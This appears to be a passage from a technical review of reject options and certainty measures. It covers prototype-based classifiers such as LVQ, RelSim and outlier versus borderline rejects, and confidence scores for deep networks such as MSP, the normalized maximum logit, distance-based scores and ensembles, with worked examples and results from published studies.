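| Measure | Definition | Gives low values to |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | largest true posterior | ambiguous inputs |
| Conf | largest estimated posterior, for example from RSLVQ | ambiguous inputs |
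| RelSim | (d⁻ − d⁺)/(d⁻ + d⁺) | ambiguous inputs and outliers |
| Dist | (d⁻ − d⁺)/(2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖²) | ambiguous inputs |
| d⁺ | −d⁺ | outliers |
| Comb | Dist and −d⁺, each with its own threshold | ambiguous inputs and outliers |

Dist is meant to be the distance to the decision boundary, but with squared distances the formula gives that distance divided by the distance between the two prototypes, w⁺ and w⁻. If there are only two prototypes, the divisor is the same for every input, but with more it can vary and change how the inputs rank. If a class has several prototypes, w⁺ and w⁻ may not share a boundary. Fischer uses the formula anyway because it gave good results with less computation than finding the true boundary.

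RelSim, Dist and d⁺ need almost no extra computation, since the classifier has already computed the distances to choose a label. They also stay up to date if the prototypes move as new data arrive.

### The same RelSim, different posteriors

This example again uses prototypes at 0 and 1, with squared distances and a variance of 0.25 for RSLVQ. All the inputs in the table get the label A.

| Input x | d⁺ | d⁻ | RelSim | Estimated posterior | Dist |
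|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 1.50 |
| −5 | 25 | 36 | 0.18 | almost 1 | 5.50 |

RelSim lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability. It is 0.6 at both x = 1/3 and x = −1, although the posterior is 0.66 at the first and 0.998 at the second. At x = −5, the posterior is within a billionth of 1, but RelSim is 0.18, lower than at x = 0.45, which is almost on the boundary. At the prototype itself, RelSim is 1, although the model gives the label a 12% chance of being wrong. RelSim also depends on whether we square the distances. Without squaring, it would be 0.33 instead of 0.60 at x = 1/3, although it would rank the inputs in the same order.

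The posterior depends on the difference between the two squared distances, while RelSim depends on their ratio. Between x = −1 and x = −5, the difference d⁻ − d⁺ grows from 3 to 11, so the posterior rises. RelSim falls because the ratio d⁺/d⁻ rises from 0.25 to 0.69, as the distances to the two prototypes become more similar in relative terms. The posterior behaves similarly to the scores of the ReLU networks described earlier, which tend to 1 far from the training data.

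RelSim has the same value at the points 1/3 and −1, so no increasing function of it can rank points in the same order as the posterior. This is a case of the grouping loss described in the previous section.

### What rejecting outliers costs

Suppose the RSLVQ model is exactly right, so the data come from two equally common normal distributions centred on the prototypes, with no outliers. Ranking by the posterior is then ideal, and we can work out how much accuracy RelSim loses.

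| RelSim threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy with RelSim | With the posterior, at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 88.7% | 97.0% |

At low thresholds, RelSim loses almost nothing, because it mostly rejects inputs near the boundary and few inputs lie far beyond the prototypes. At a threshold of 0.9, it accepts only inputs close to a prototype and rejects many that lie further from the boundary, which are the least likely to be misclassified in this model. Its accuracy stops improving, and a higher threshold would lower it towards 88.1%, the accuracy at the prototypes.

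The result reverses if the far-out inputs come from a broken sensor and their labels are no better than guesses. The posterior would then accept all of them before any ordinary input, and RelSim would reject them among the first. The choice between the two measures therefore depends partly on an assumption about inputs unlike the training data, which can't be tested with data from the same source as the training set.

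### The accepted region is a ball

For a given threshold θ, we can work out exactly which inputs RelSim accepts. The condition RelSim ≥ θ is the same as

d⁻ ≥ k d⁺, with k = (1 + θ)/(1 − θ).

For θ = 0.6, k is 4. Since the distances are squared, the classifier accepts an input if it is at least twice as far from the rival prototype as from its own. In geometry, the points that satisfy such a condition form a ball. To see this, put the two prototypes at (0, 0) and (1, 0) in a plane. An input (x, y) is acceptable for the first prototype if

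(1 − x)² + y² ≥ k(x² + y²).

Collecting terms and completing the square gives

(x + 1/(k − 1))² + y² ≤ k/(k − 1)².

This is a disc with radius √k/(k − 1) and its centre at x = −1/(k − 1), on the side of the prototype away from the rival. For θ = 0.6, the centre is at −1/3 and the radius is 2/3, so the disc's edge crosses the line through the prototypes at −1 and 1/3, the two inputs from the table with a RelSim of 0.6.

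Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues (2024), in *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification*, state the general theorem. In any number of dimensions, the accepted region of w⁺ is a ball whose poles are the points w⁺ + λ(w⁻ − w⁺) with

λ = (θ − 1 ± √(1 − θ²))/(2θ).

The ball shrinks to the prototype as θ approaches 1 and grows to fill the prototype's whole side of the boundary as θ approaches 0. A threshold on RSLVQ's posterior, by contrast, accepts everything beyond a flat surface parallel to the boundary. In the example, a posterior threshold of 0.9 accepts every input to the left of −0.05, however far away.

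The size of the ball is proportional to the distance between the two prototypes and doesn't depend on the spread of the data. With prototypes 10 apart instead of 1, the radius at θ = 0.6 would be 6.7, even if every training example lay within 0.1 of its prototype. The same threshold can therefore be strict in one cell and lax in another, which is why a later section introduces local thresholds.

If w⁺ has several rivals with other labels, an input must satisfy the condition for each of them, so the accepted region is the intersection of the balls. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) use conditions of this kind in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*. They explain a rejection by finding the smallest change to the input that would make the classifier accept it. In the one-dimensional example, an input at 0.40 would have to move by 0.07, to 1/3, and one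 at −5 by 4, to −1. With many features, their method minimizes the total size of the changes, which tends to leave most features unchanged.

### Borderline cases and outliers

RelSim is low both for a patient who lies between healthy and ill and for one whose measurements look like nothing in the training data, so a doctor can't tell from RelSim alone why the system rejected a case. The doctor will want to know the reason, because more evidence about the disease would help with the first patient, whereas someone should probably repeat the second patient's measurements.

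Brinkrolf and colleagues separate borderline cases from outliers by checking whether a rejected input lies between the classes. Their definition of "between" includes the line segment joining the prototypes and every point on the decision boundary that lies between an accepted point of one class and an accepted point of the other. The smallest convex region containing all these points is a double cone with its tips at the two prototypes. It is widest at the decision boundary, where its radius equals the radius r of the accepted balls. Rejected inputs inside the cone are borderline cases, and the rest are outliers.

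To test an input, we measure how far it lies along the line from w⁺ to w⁻, as a fraction s of the distance between them, and how far it lies from that line. Up to the boundary at s = 1/2, the cone's radius is 2sr. In the plane with θ = 0.6, the point (0.4, 0.3) has a RelSim of 0.29, so the classifier rejects it. It is a borderline case because its distance from the line, 0.3, is less than the cone's radius there, 0.53. The point (0.4, 3) has a RelSim of 0.01 and is an outlier because it lies far outside the cone.

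"Outlier" has a geometric meaning here and doesn't depend on how rare a point is in the data. The point (0.1, 0.6) counts as an outlier even though it is only 0.61 from its prototype, while the classifier accepts (−1, 0), which is at distance 1.

Brinkrolf and colleagues tested the method with GMLVQ on 147 patients with benign or malignant adrenal tumours, described by 32 steroid measurements. As they raised the threshold from zero, the classifier at first rejected only borderline cases, and accuracy rose with the number rejected. It began rejecting outliers at a threshold of about 0.7. Rejecting the first few outliers raised accuracy, but rejecting more did not, which suggests that the dataset contains few real outliers.

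They then altered the data of patients that the classifier had accepted, to create borderline cases and outliers. They blended the data of two patients from different classes, copied features from one to the other, or added random noise with standard deviation σ to some features. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The last column of the table shows what remains after both kinds of rejection.

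| Alteration | Borderline | Outlier | Still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 blend of two patients | 82% | under 1% | 18% |
| One feature copied | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Five features copied | 26% | 5% | 69% |
| Noise in five features, σ = 1 | 11% | 6% | 83% |
| Noise in one feature, σ = 5 | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| Noise in five features, σ = 5 | 7% | 61% | 32% |

The result for blends is nearly guaranteed, because the definition counts boundary points between two accepted patients as borderline. The other rows are better evidence. Copying features from the other class produced mainly borderline cases, and strong noise produced mainly outliers, as hoped.

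The last row also shows that RelSim can miss faulty data. Even with strong noise in five of the 32 features, the classifier accepted about a third of the patients. The learned metric is probably the reason. GMLVQ gives little weight to features that don't help separate the classes, so an error in one of them hardly changes any distance. When Brinkrolf and colleagues left out the learned transformation, noise in any feature was likely to produce outliers. A patient's label may still be correct if the faulty measurement is irrelevant to it, but a laboratory that wants to find broken instruments needs another check.

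### The 2014 comparison

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, compared all six measures in 2014 on five datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | artificial | two overlapping clusters in a plane, with added uniform noise |
| Image Segmentation | 2,310 image patches, 19 features | seven classes, such as brick and sky |
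| COIL-20 | 1,440 pictures, reduced to 30 features | twenty objects, each photographed at 72 angles |
| Tecator | 215 infrared spectra of meat, 100 bands | high or low fat content |
| Haberman | 306 patients, three features | five-year survival after breast cancer surgery |

They trained RSLVQ, GLVQ and GMLVQ with one prototype per class and ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times for each. Each time, they split the data anew into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Every accuracy-reject curve is therefore an average over 100 runs.

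The true posteriors are known only for the Gaussian clusters, so the measures could be compared with the ideal only on that data. With RSLVQ, the curves for Conf, Dist and Comb had nearly the same shape as the Bayes curve. The paper reports the same for RelSim, Dist and Comb with GLVQ and GMLVQ. Fischer's thesis gives a more cautious account of the same experiment, in which GLVQ fell short of the Bayes curve because its distance ignores the clusters' different spreads along the two axes. GMLVQ learned to account for these spreads and matched the ideal until it had rejected about 25% of the inputs. Beyond that, RelSim's accuracy dropped, which Fischer attributes to correct predictions that RelSim wrongly scores as outliers. The calculation with two normal distributions above shows the same pattern.

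On the four real datasets, RelSim and Dist generally came close to Comb, which was the best measure in nearly all cases. The exceptions were Tecator with GLVQ, and Haberman with GLVQ and RSLVQ. Fischer explains a similar result on Haberman by noting that one class has only about a third as many patients as the other. LVQ models tend to represent only the larger class properly, so they make errors on the smaller one at all levels of certainty. Rejecting the least certain predictions then removes right and wrong ones in roughly the same proportion.

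The measure d⁺ did poorly on every dataset. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because the data contain more ambiguous inputs than outliers. That would also explain why Dist, which ignores outliers, did so well. These datasets are therefore a weak test of RelSim's main advantage, and the measures could rank differently on faulty or unfamiliar inputs.

Comb's lead is also overstated, because Fischer and colleagues searched for the best pair of thresholds at each point of the curve. The two-score version of AURC described earlier has the same problem.

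Conf and Dist agree on RSLVQ partly because they must rank inputs identically when there are two classes, one prototype per class and a shared variance. In that case, the logarithm of the posterior odds is (d⁻ − d⁺)/2σ², and Dist is the same difference divided by another constant. Gaussian clusters, Tecator and Haberman all have two classes, so only Image Segmentation and COIL-20 could show a real difference. Dist was better than Conf on COIL-20, which suggests that RSLVQ's posteriors were poor there.

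RelSim and Conf are harder to compare because the experiments used RelSim with GLVQ and GMLVQ but Conf with RSLVQ. A difference between their curves may therefore come from the classifier rather than the measure. The paper concludes that GMLVQ with RelSim comes close to the best possible rejection in almost all settings. This is reasonable as a recommendation to use the two together, but the only evidence for RelSim alone comes from one artificial dataset for which the ideal rejection is known.

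### Comparisons with other classifiers

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing continued this work in *Efficient rejection strategies for prototype-based classification* (*Neurocomputing*, 2015). The thesis chapter that draws on this paper also compares prototype classifiers with support vector machines (SVMs), using Platt scaling to turn the SVM's margins into certainty values.

Without rejection, the SVM was more accurate than RSLVQ and GMLVQ on every real dataset except Haberman. The gap narrowed as the classifiers rejected more inputs. LGMLVQ, which has a separate metric for each prototype, came very close to the SVM even without rejection. On COIL-20, the SVM was right nearly 100% of the time, so it had almost no errors to reject. The prototype classifiers were much simpler. The SVM stored on average 266 training examples for Image Segmentation and 146 for Haberman, while the LVQ models used seven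 prototypes for Image Segmentation and two for Haberman.

Fischer also tested whether Conf works better with a Gaussian mixture model than with RSLVQ. RSLVQ learns only what separates the classes, while the mixture model fits a normal distribution to the inputs of each class and derives the posteriors from these distributions. On four datasets, RSLVQ did as well as the mixture model or better, with and without rejection, even though the mixture model could adapt its variance to each class and feature.

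The mixture model's Conf had another problem. On Gaussian clusters, Image Segmentation and Tecator, its curve stopped at a fairly high coverage because the next threshold rejected all the remaining predictions. On Tecator, nearly all the posteriors were close to 1. The problem is partly due to the method, because Fischer spaced the thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores. If most scores lie between 0.9999 and 1, a single step can reject them all. Sorting the predictions and rejecting them one at a time would avoid this, except where the computer has rounded several posteriors to exactly 1. Even then, their log odds would usually still differ.

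One can also build a probability out of RelSim. The method in Artelt and colleagues trains a separate LVQ model for each pair of classes, uses Platt scaling to convert each model's RelSim into a probability, and combines the results. If r₁₂ and r₁₃ are the probabilities of class 1 against classes 2 and 3, the combined estimate for three classes is

1/(1/r₁₂ + 1/r₁₃ − 1),

after which the method rescales the three estimates to sum to one. With r₁₂ = 0.8 and r₁₃ = 0.9, the estimate for class 1 is 0.73 before rescaling. Twenty classes would need 190 models, so this gives up much of RelSim's cheapness. With only two classes, Platt scaling leaves RelSim's order, and therefore rejection, unchanged.

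Brinkrolf and Hammer (2020), in *Time integration and reject options for probabilistic output of pairwise LVQ*, compared probabilities from pairwise models with a distance-based measure. The probabilities often gave better results than standard LVQ, but the advantage disappeared when LVQ learned its metric. This agrees with the results on Gaussian clusters, where GLVQ fell short and GMLVQ did not. A good distance seems to matter more than whether the final score is a probability. (A later section covers distances between the internal features of deep networks, where the network itself has learned the space.)

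### Unbalanced classes

All these comparisons judge a measure by accuracy, which can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. In the Haberman data, always predicting the larger class would be right 73.5% of the time. Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, therefore plot precision and recall against coverage, computing both on the accepted inputs only. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.

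Accuracy can rise while the other two fall. For example, suppose 30 of 100 patients have a malignant tumour, which counts as positive.

| | No rejection | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, called malignant | 24 | 2 |
| Malignant, called benign | 6 | 1 |
| Benign, called malignant | 5 | 1 |
| Benign, called benign | 65 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 95% |
| Precision | 83% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 67% |

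The high threshold accepts 40 patients, nearly all with benign tumours. Accuracy improves because benign tumours are easy for this classifier, but the classifier becomes less reliable on the few malignant tumours it still labels.

Fischer and Wollstadt found this pattern in real data. They used Conf with RSLVQ and RelSim with GMLVQ and LGMLVQ, again with ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. On the adrenal tumour data, where 45 of the 147 patients had a malignant tumour, accuracy kept rising at high thresholds while precision and recall fell. Precision stayed close to accuracy as long as the classifier accepted at least 80% of the patients, but recall differed from accuracy even in that range. The same decline appeared at low coverage on Tecator and Haberman, and was strongest on Tecator. (Fischer and Wollstadt give Tecator's classes as 36% and 64% of the samples, whereas the 2014 paper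 describes them as equal in size.) On the Gaussian clusters, whose classes are equally common, all three curves stayed close to those of the Bayes classifier until about 20% of the inputs were rejected.

Recall on the accepted inputs leaves out the positive cases that the system rejected. In the invented example, 27 of the 30 malignant tumours go to a doctor, and the recall of 67% is calculated from only the other three. If the doctor diagnoses all 27 correctly, the clinic misses one malignant tumour at the high threshold, compared with six without rejection. The falling recall is still a reason to trust the system's "benign" and "malignant" labels less than its accuracy suggests, but it doesn't imply that the clinic as a whole misses more cancers.

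*Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (Hasler and Fischer, 2024) avoids having to choose one summary measure by plotting how many accepted inputs of each true class receive each label as coverage changes. In its artificial example, 80 people are ill and 160 are healthy, and the Bayes classifier labels them using the true posteriors. Accuracy hardly changes until the classifier has rejected about 70% of the people, then rises steeply because the number of healthy people labelled ill drops sharply while the number of ill people labelled correctly stays about the same.

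## Which certainty measures work best in deep networks?

No certainty measure is best for every deep network. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is hard to beat on some networks, but on others it does poorly and a different function of the same logits ranks predictions much better. Averaging the predictions of several networks is the most dependable improvement, but it multiplies the computation required. Distances to training examples help mainly when inputs differ from the training data, and they work best combined with the logits.

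### Measures computed from the logits

The measures that need the least extra computation use only the logits, which the network already produces. The table gives their values for two invented inputs to a three-class network. Input A has logits of 5, 4 and 0, and input B has logits of 3, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Definition | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest softmax probability | 0.73 | 0.79 |
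| Softmax margin | gap between the two largest probabilities | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Negative entropy | sum of p log p over all classes | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Maximum logit | largest logit | 5 | 3 |
| Logit margin | gap between the two largest logits | 1 | 2 |
| Normalized maximum logit | largest logit after the rescaling below, with p = 4 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The MSP and both margins rank B higher, because its predicted label is further ahead of the next class. Negative entropy ranks A higher, because nearly all of A's probability lies on two classes, while B's is spread over three. The maximum logit also ranks A higher, but with less justification, because adding 10 to every logit of B would raise its maximum logit to 13 without changing its probabilities.

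Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed the normalized maximum logit. We subtract the mean μ from every logit and divide the largest result by the p-norm of all of them,

(z₁ − μ) / (Σ |z_j − μ|^p)^(1/p),

where z₁ is the largest logit. For input B, the mean is 1.67, so the logits become 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67. With p = 4, the norm is 1.37 and the score is 0.97.

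Raising p in the normalized maximum logit gives the largest logits more weight, which matters when there are many classes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives its predicted class a logit of 8, one rival a logit of 6, and the other 998 classes logits close to 0. The MSP is 1 divided by a sum in which the predicted class counts as 1, the rival as e⁻², or 0.14, and the other 998 classes together as 0.33. The 998 implausible classes therefore lower the MSP more than the rival does. In the corresponding sum for the normalized maximum logit with p = 5, the rival counts as (6/8)⁵, or 0.24, and the other 998 classes as practically nothing.

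Low-ranked classes also influence the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in real networks. For the image network EfficientNet-B3, Cattelan and Silva calculated that the classes ranked 100th or lower together affect the MSP twice as much as the second-ranked class does, but affect the normalized maximum logit only 2% as much. A low softmax temperature also reduces the influence of these classes, but it can suppress plausible alternatives to the top class too.

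With two classes, the MSP, both margins and negative entropy rank predictions in the same order, because each depends only on the gap between the two logits. The normalized maximum logit is useless in this case because the two centred logits are equal and opposite, so every input gets the same score.

### Normalized AURC

To compare networks of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva rescale AURC:

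normalized AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect order) / (error rate − AURC of a perfect order).

A perfect ordering scores 0, and a random one scores 1 on average. The ten predictions from the start of the report score (0.1532 − 0.0647)/(0.30 − 0.0647) = 0.38. The two classifiers there that had the same AURC of 0.065 now get different scores: 0.61 for the one with a single error at rank 6, and 0 for the one with its three errors ranked last.

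### Eighty-four ImageNet networks

Cattelan and Silva took 84 networks pretrained on ImageNet from public software libraries. They randomly split the 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated each experiment with ten different splits. For each network, they chose the value of p or the temperature that gave the lowest AURC on the tuning images. The table shows the normalized AURC for two of the networks.

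| Measure | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

As noted in the discussion of calibration, no threshold on the MSP could bring EfficientNet-V2-XL above 95% accuracy. After tuning, the network reached 98% accuracy at 55% coverage. The plain maximum logit was the worst measure for this network and the normalized version was the best, so the gain came from the normalization. The logit margin did nearly as well without any tuning.

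For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no alternative was usefully better than MSP. The logit margin and the normalized maximum logit ranked its predictions slightly worse than MSP did.

Most of the 84 networks resembled EfficientNet-V2-XL more than VGG16, and normalized AURC improved by more than 0.01 in 58 of them. Averaged over all 84, the gain was 0.069 for the normalized maximum logit, 0.058 for the MSP with a temperature tuned for AURC, 0.055 for the logit margin, and 0.037 for the usual temperature tuned for log loss. These averages count the gain as zero when a new measure does not help, on the assumption that the user would go back to the MSP. They therefore leave out the harm to networks like VGG16, and a user needs some labelled data to find out whether a measure helps her network.

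Fewer than 500 labelled images, less than one per class, were enough to tune p almost perfectly on ImageNet. Setting p to 5 for every network gave nearly the same average gain as tuning it. Tuning a temperature took more data, and with 500 images its average gain fell to 0.052.

Once each network used its better measure, its AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Before that, choosing a network for rejection seemed to require a trade-off, because some of the more accurate networks ranked their predictions poorly. For ImageNet networks, it now seems reasonable to choose the most accurate one and fix its certainty measure if necessary.

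### Why underconfident networks rank badly

Cattelan and Silva first expected normalization to work by correcting overconfidence. Training can inflate a network's logits, and they thought the inflation might be greatest where the network had overfitted and was likely to be wrong. Dividing the logits by their norm would then lower the scores of likely errors.

The results contradicted this. Networks that gave many predictions an MSP above 0.999 tended to rank their predictions well already and gained little, while those with more moderate scores ranked them badly and gained the most. The problem was therefore underconfidence, particularly leaving too much probability on unlikely classes. This lowers the MSP by amounts that have little to do with whether the label is right.

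This would also explain why the successful measures improved the same networks. The logit margin, a low temperature and the normalized maximum logit all reduce the weight of the smallest logits, so they can improve a network only a little if those logits do no harm.

It is less clear why some networks are underconfident. Label smoothing and mixup are plausible causes, but the study compared pretrained networks from public libraries and didn't vary how they were trained, so it can't separate the effects of these techniques from those of other differences between the networks.

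The gains carried over to damaged images, although the tuning had used only undamaged ones. A ResNet-50 that was 80.8% accurate on ordinary photographs was 58.9% accurate at the second of five levels of damage. By accepting only its most confident predictions, it could get back to 80.8% accuracy on the images it accepted. It could accept 52% of the damaged images with the MSP and 59% with the normalized maximum logit.

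### Distances in feature space

Distance measures compare an input with the training examples. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows, so most methods use the network's features, the few hundred or few thousand numbers that one of its last layers outputs.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

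The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example, after leaving out a chosen share of examples in sparse regions, which may be outliers. If an input is at distance 3 from the nearest other class and 2 from the predicted class, its trust score is 3/2 = 1.5. When the predicted class is also the nearest, the trust score ranks inputs in the same order as RelSim would with the same distances. But a separate classifier chooses the label, so the nearest examples can belong to a different class, in which case the score falls below 1.

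Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a high trust score means the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier, and a low one means it disagrees. The result doesn't guarantee that the score finds errors, since the Bayes classifier is itself often wrong where classes overlap.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues on five small datasets, the trust score beat the classifier's own confidence for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On one of these datasets, of handwritten digits, the score's advantage shrank as they trained the network for longer and the network became more accurate. On larger image datasets, the score gave little or no improvement for networks that were right 94% to 99% of the time. It also failed to help on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was only 70%, so high accuracy can't be the only reason for the poor results. Jiang and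 colleagues suggest that the large number of dimensions is to blame, but reducing the features to 20 dimensions made little difference.

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the features normally vary. For each class i, we compute the mean feature vector μ_i, and for all the classes together a covariance matrix Σ. The score of an input with features φ is the largest value, over the classes, of

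−(φ − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_i).

A difference of 3 from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance along a direction where the features have a standard deviation of 3, and 9 where the standard deviation is 1. The nearest-neighbour score is simply minus the distance to the k-th closest training example, whatever its class.

Both scores measure only how close an input is to the training data, so they can miss ambiguous inputs, as d⁺ does in prototype classifiers.

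Heng and Soh change these two scores by separating the training examples that the classifier labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. Their Δ-MDS score is the Mahalanobis score computed from the correct examples minus the one computed from the wrong examples. Their Δ-KNN score is

log v − log u,

where u is the distance to the k-th nearest correct example and v the distance to the k-th nearest wrong one. An input with u = 2 and v = 3 scores 0.41, and one with u = 2 and v = 1 scores −0.69. In practice, they average the logarithms over the k nearest examples of each kind, with k between 25 and 50.

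This difference approximates the likelihood ratio from the section on Chow's rule. In a space with D dimensions, the density of examples around a point is roughly proportional to 1/rᴰ, where r is the distance to the k-th nearest example. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is therefore about D(log v − log u) plus a constant, which ranks predictions in the same order as Δ-KNN. The argument is exact only with unlimited data. Δ-MDS instead assumes that the features of correct predictions and those of wrong predictions each follow a normal distribution.

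Both Δ scores also need enough errors to measure from. A network that has learned its training set almost perfectly makes few errors on it, so the scores may need a separate set of labelled examples.

### Ensembles and learned rejectors

Other methods train extra networks or change how the network is trained. An ensemble combines networks trained from different random starting points. The certainty measure can be their average MSP or the entropy of their outputs, which is high when the networks disagree.

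Learned rejectors train part of a network to recognize likely errors. Deep Gamblers adds a "don't know" output and gives the network partial credit for using it. With the payoff set to 2, a true-class probability of 0.3 and a "don't know" probability of 0.6 count in the training loss as a true-class probability of 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6. SelectiveNet learns which inputs to accept at a coverage chosen in advance, so each coverage requires its own network. ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier gives a wrong label 0.9 and the true class 0.05, the second network should output 0.05.

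Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets, at seven coverages from 70% to 99%. They divided each method's selective risk by the error rate of always predicting the most common class, to keep hard datasets from dominating the average. The table shows the two best and two worst methods for tasks with more than two classes.

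| Method | Relative error at 99% coverage | At 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average MSP | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| MSP of one network | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Score trained to put errors last | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Score trained to predict the loss | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble with the average MSP had the best average rank at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were always statistically indistinguishable from it. On two-class tasks at 70% coverage, it was no better than a single network's MSP (0.365 against 0.363). The ensembles had ten members, so they took about ten times as long to train as a single network. The more recent experiments by Rabanser and Papernot and by Albzour and Lam, described earlier, also favour ensembles.

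Franc and colleagues proposed the two methods at the bottom of the table, and the score trained to put errors last did much better in their own experiments than in the table. One likely reason is that Pugnana and colleagues trained the classifier for these methods on half of the training data and kept the other half for learning the score, which makes the classifier less accurate. The lower accuracy doesn't explain everything, because rejecting the least certain 30% of inputs should still have reduced the error rate, and it didn't for the score trained to predict the loss.

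Training with a learned rejector can improve the classifier even if the rejector's own score is poor. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that, after training with some of these methods, the ordinary MSP is better than the special output at choosing which predictions to reject. Tests of a new rejector should therefore include the MSP of the same trained network.

A method with a low error rate can also reject some classes disproportionately. In seven two-class datasets where the smaller class made up at most a quarter of the cases, nearly all the methods rejected that class disproportionately. The exceptions were two methods designed to protect the ranking of the two classes relative to each other. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods cut the smaller class's share of accepted cases to less than half its original share.

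### Ordinary test data and outliers

Many distance measures come from research on detecting outliers, which usually tests whether a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong test for catching a classifier's errors. The test may count a slightly blurred photograph as an outlier even though the classifier labels it correctly, and it counts a score as successful when it keeps an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong.

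They therefore used AURC to compare methods from several research fields, both on ordinary images and under four kinds of change in the data. The table shows part of their results for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| New varieties of known classes | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
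| Mixed with the classes of CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Mixed with house numbers | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.470 |

The AURCs in the last two rows are high partly because every image of an unknown class counts as an error. If half of the images belong to unknown classes, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.15. AURCs are therefore comparable only within a row.

The MSP was best in the first three rows, where every image belongs to a class the network knows. The Mahalanobis distance was better than the MSP only for some unknown classes. Its AURC was never less than half the MSP's, and it was more than double the MSP's for new varieties of known classes. Across all the datasets and both kinds of network, no method beat the MSP, or its average over repeated predictions with dropout, on the whole range of changes.

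Pugnana and colleagues ran a more extreme test with images of random pixels, which an ideal system would always reject. No method did so on every dataset. At a threshold meant to accept 70% of ordinary images, an ensemble that used the entropy of its outputs accepted 15% of the random ones on average, and one that used the average MSP accepted 22%. The entropy ensemble was the best of all the methods on this test, but on ordinary data it was significantly worse than the leading methods at some coverages, which is a reason to use separate scores for errors and outliers.

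### When distance adds something to the logits

The logits of most networks are weighted sums of the features. With 512 features and 10 classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Distances between feature vectors can detect these changes, but measures based only on the logits can't. This is a reason to expect distances to help with unfamiliar inputs, though the changes may be unrelated to errors.

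Heng and Soh tested this on images that show the same classes but look different, such as sketches, damaged photographs and a newly collected ImageNet test set. They mixed each kind with ordinary ImageNet images. Their two image networks were a version of CLIP, which matches images with written class names and needs no training on ImageNet, and EVA, which had ordinary supervised training. They also tested a small text network on Amazon reviews from new sources. The table shows the normalized AURC, averaged over four test sets for each image network.

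| Measure | CLIP | EVA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Maximum logit | 0.502 | 0.372 | 0.416 |
| Logit margin | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.619 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.567 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.422 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Δ-MDS + logit margin | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.401 |
| Δ-KNN + logit margin | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

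Comparing the distances to correct and wrong examples greatly improved the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, more than halving the normalized AURC of both for CLIP. But these Δ scores on their own were only about as good as the logit margin, which needs no training examples.

The combinations add the two scores, weighted so that neither dominates. For the image networks, they were better than either score alone, but most of the improvement over the MSP came from the logit margin. For EVA, switching from the MSP to the margin lowered the normalized AURC by 0.092, and adding Δ-MDS lowered it by another 0.015. For the reviews, the margin was slightly worse than the MSP, and the best result, 0.387, came from adding Δ-MDS to the MSP.

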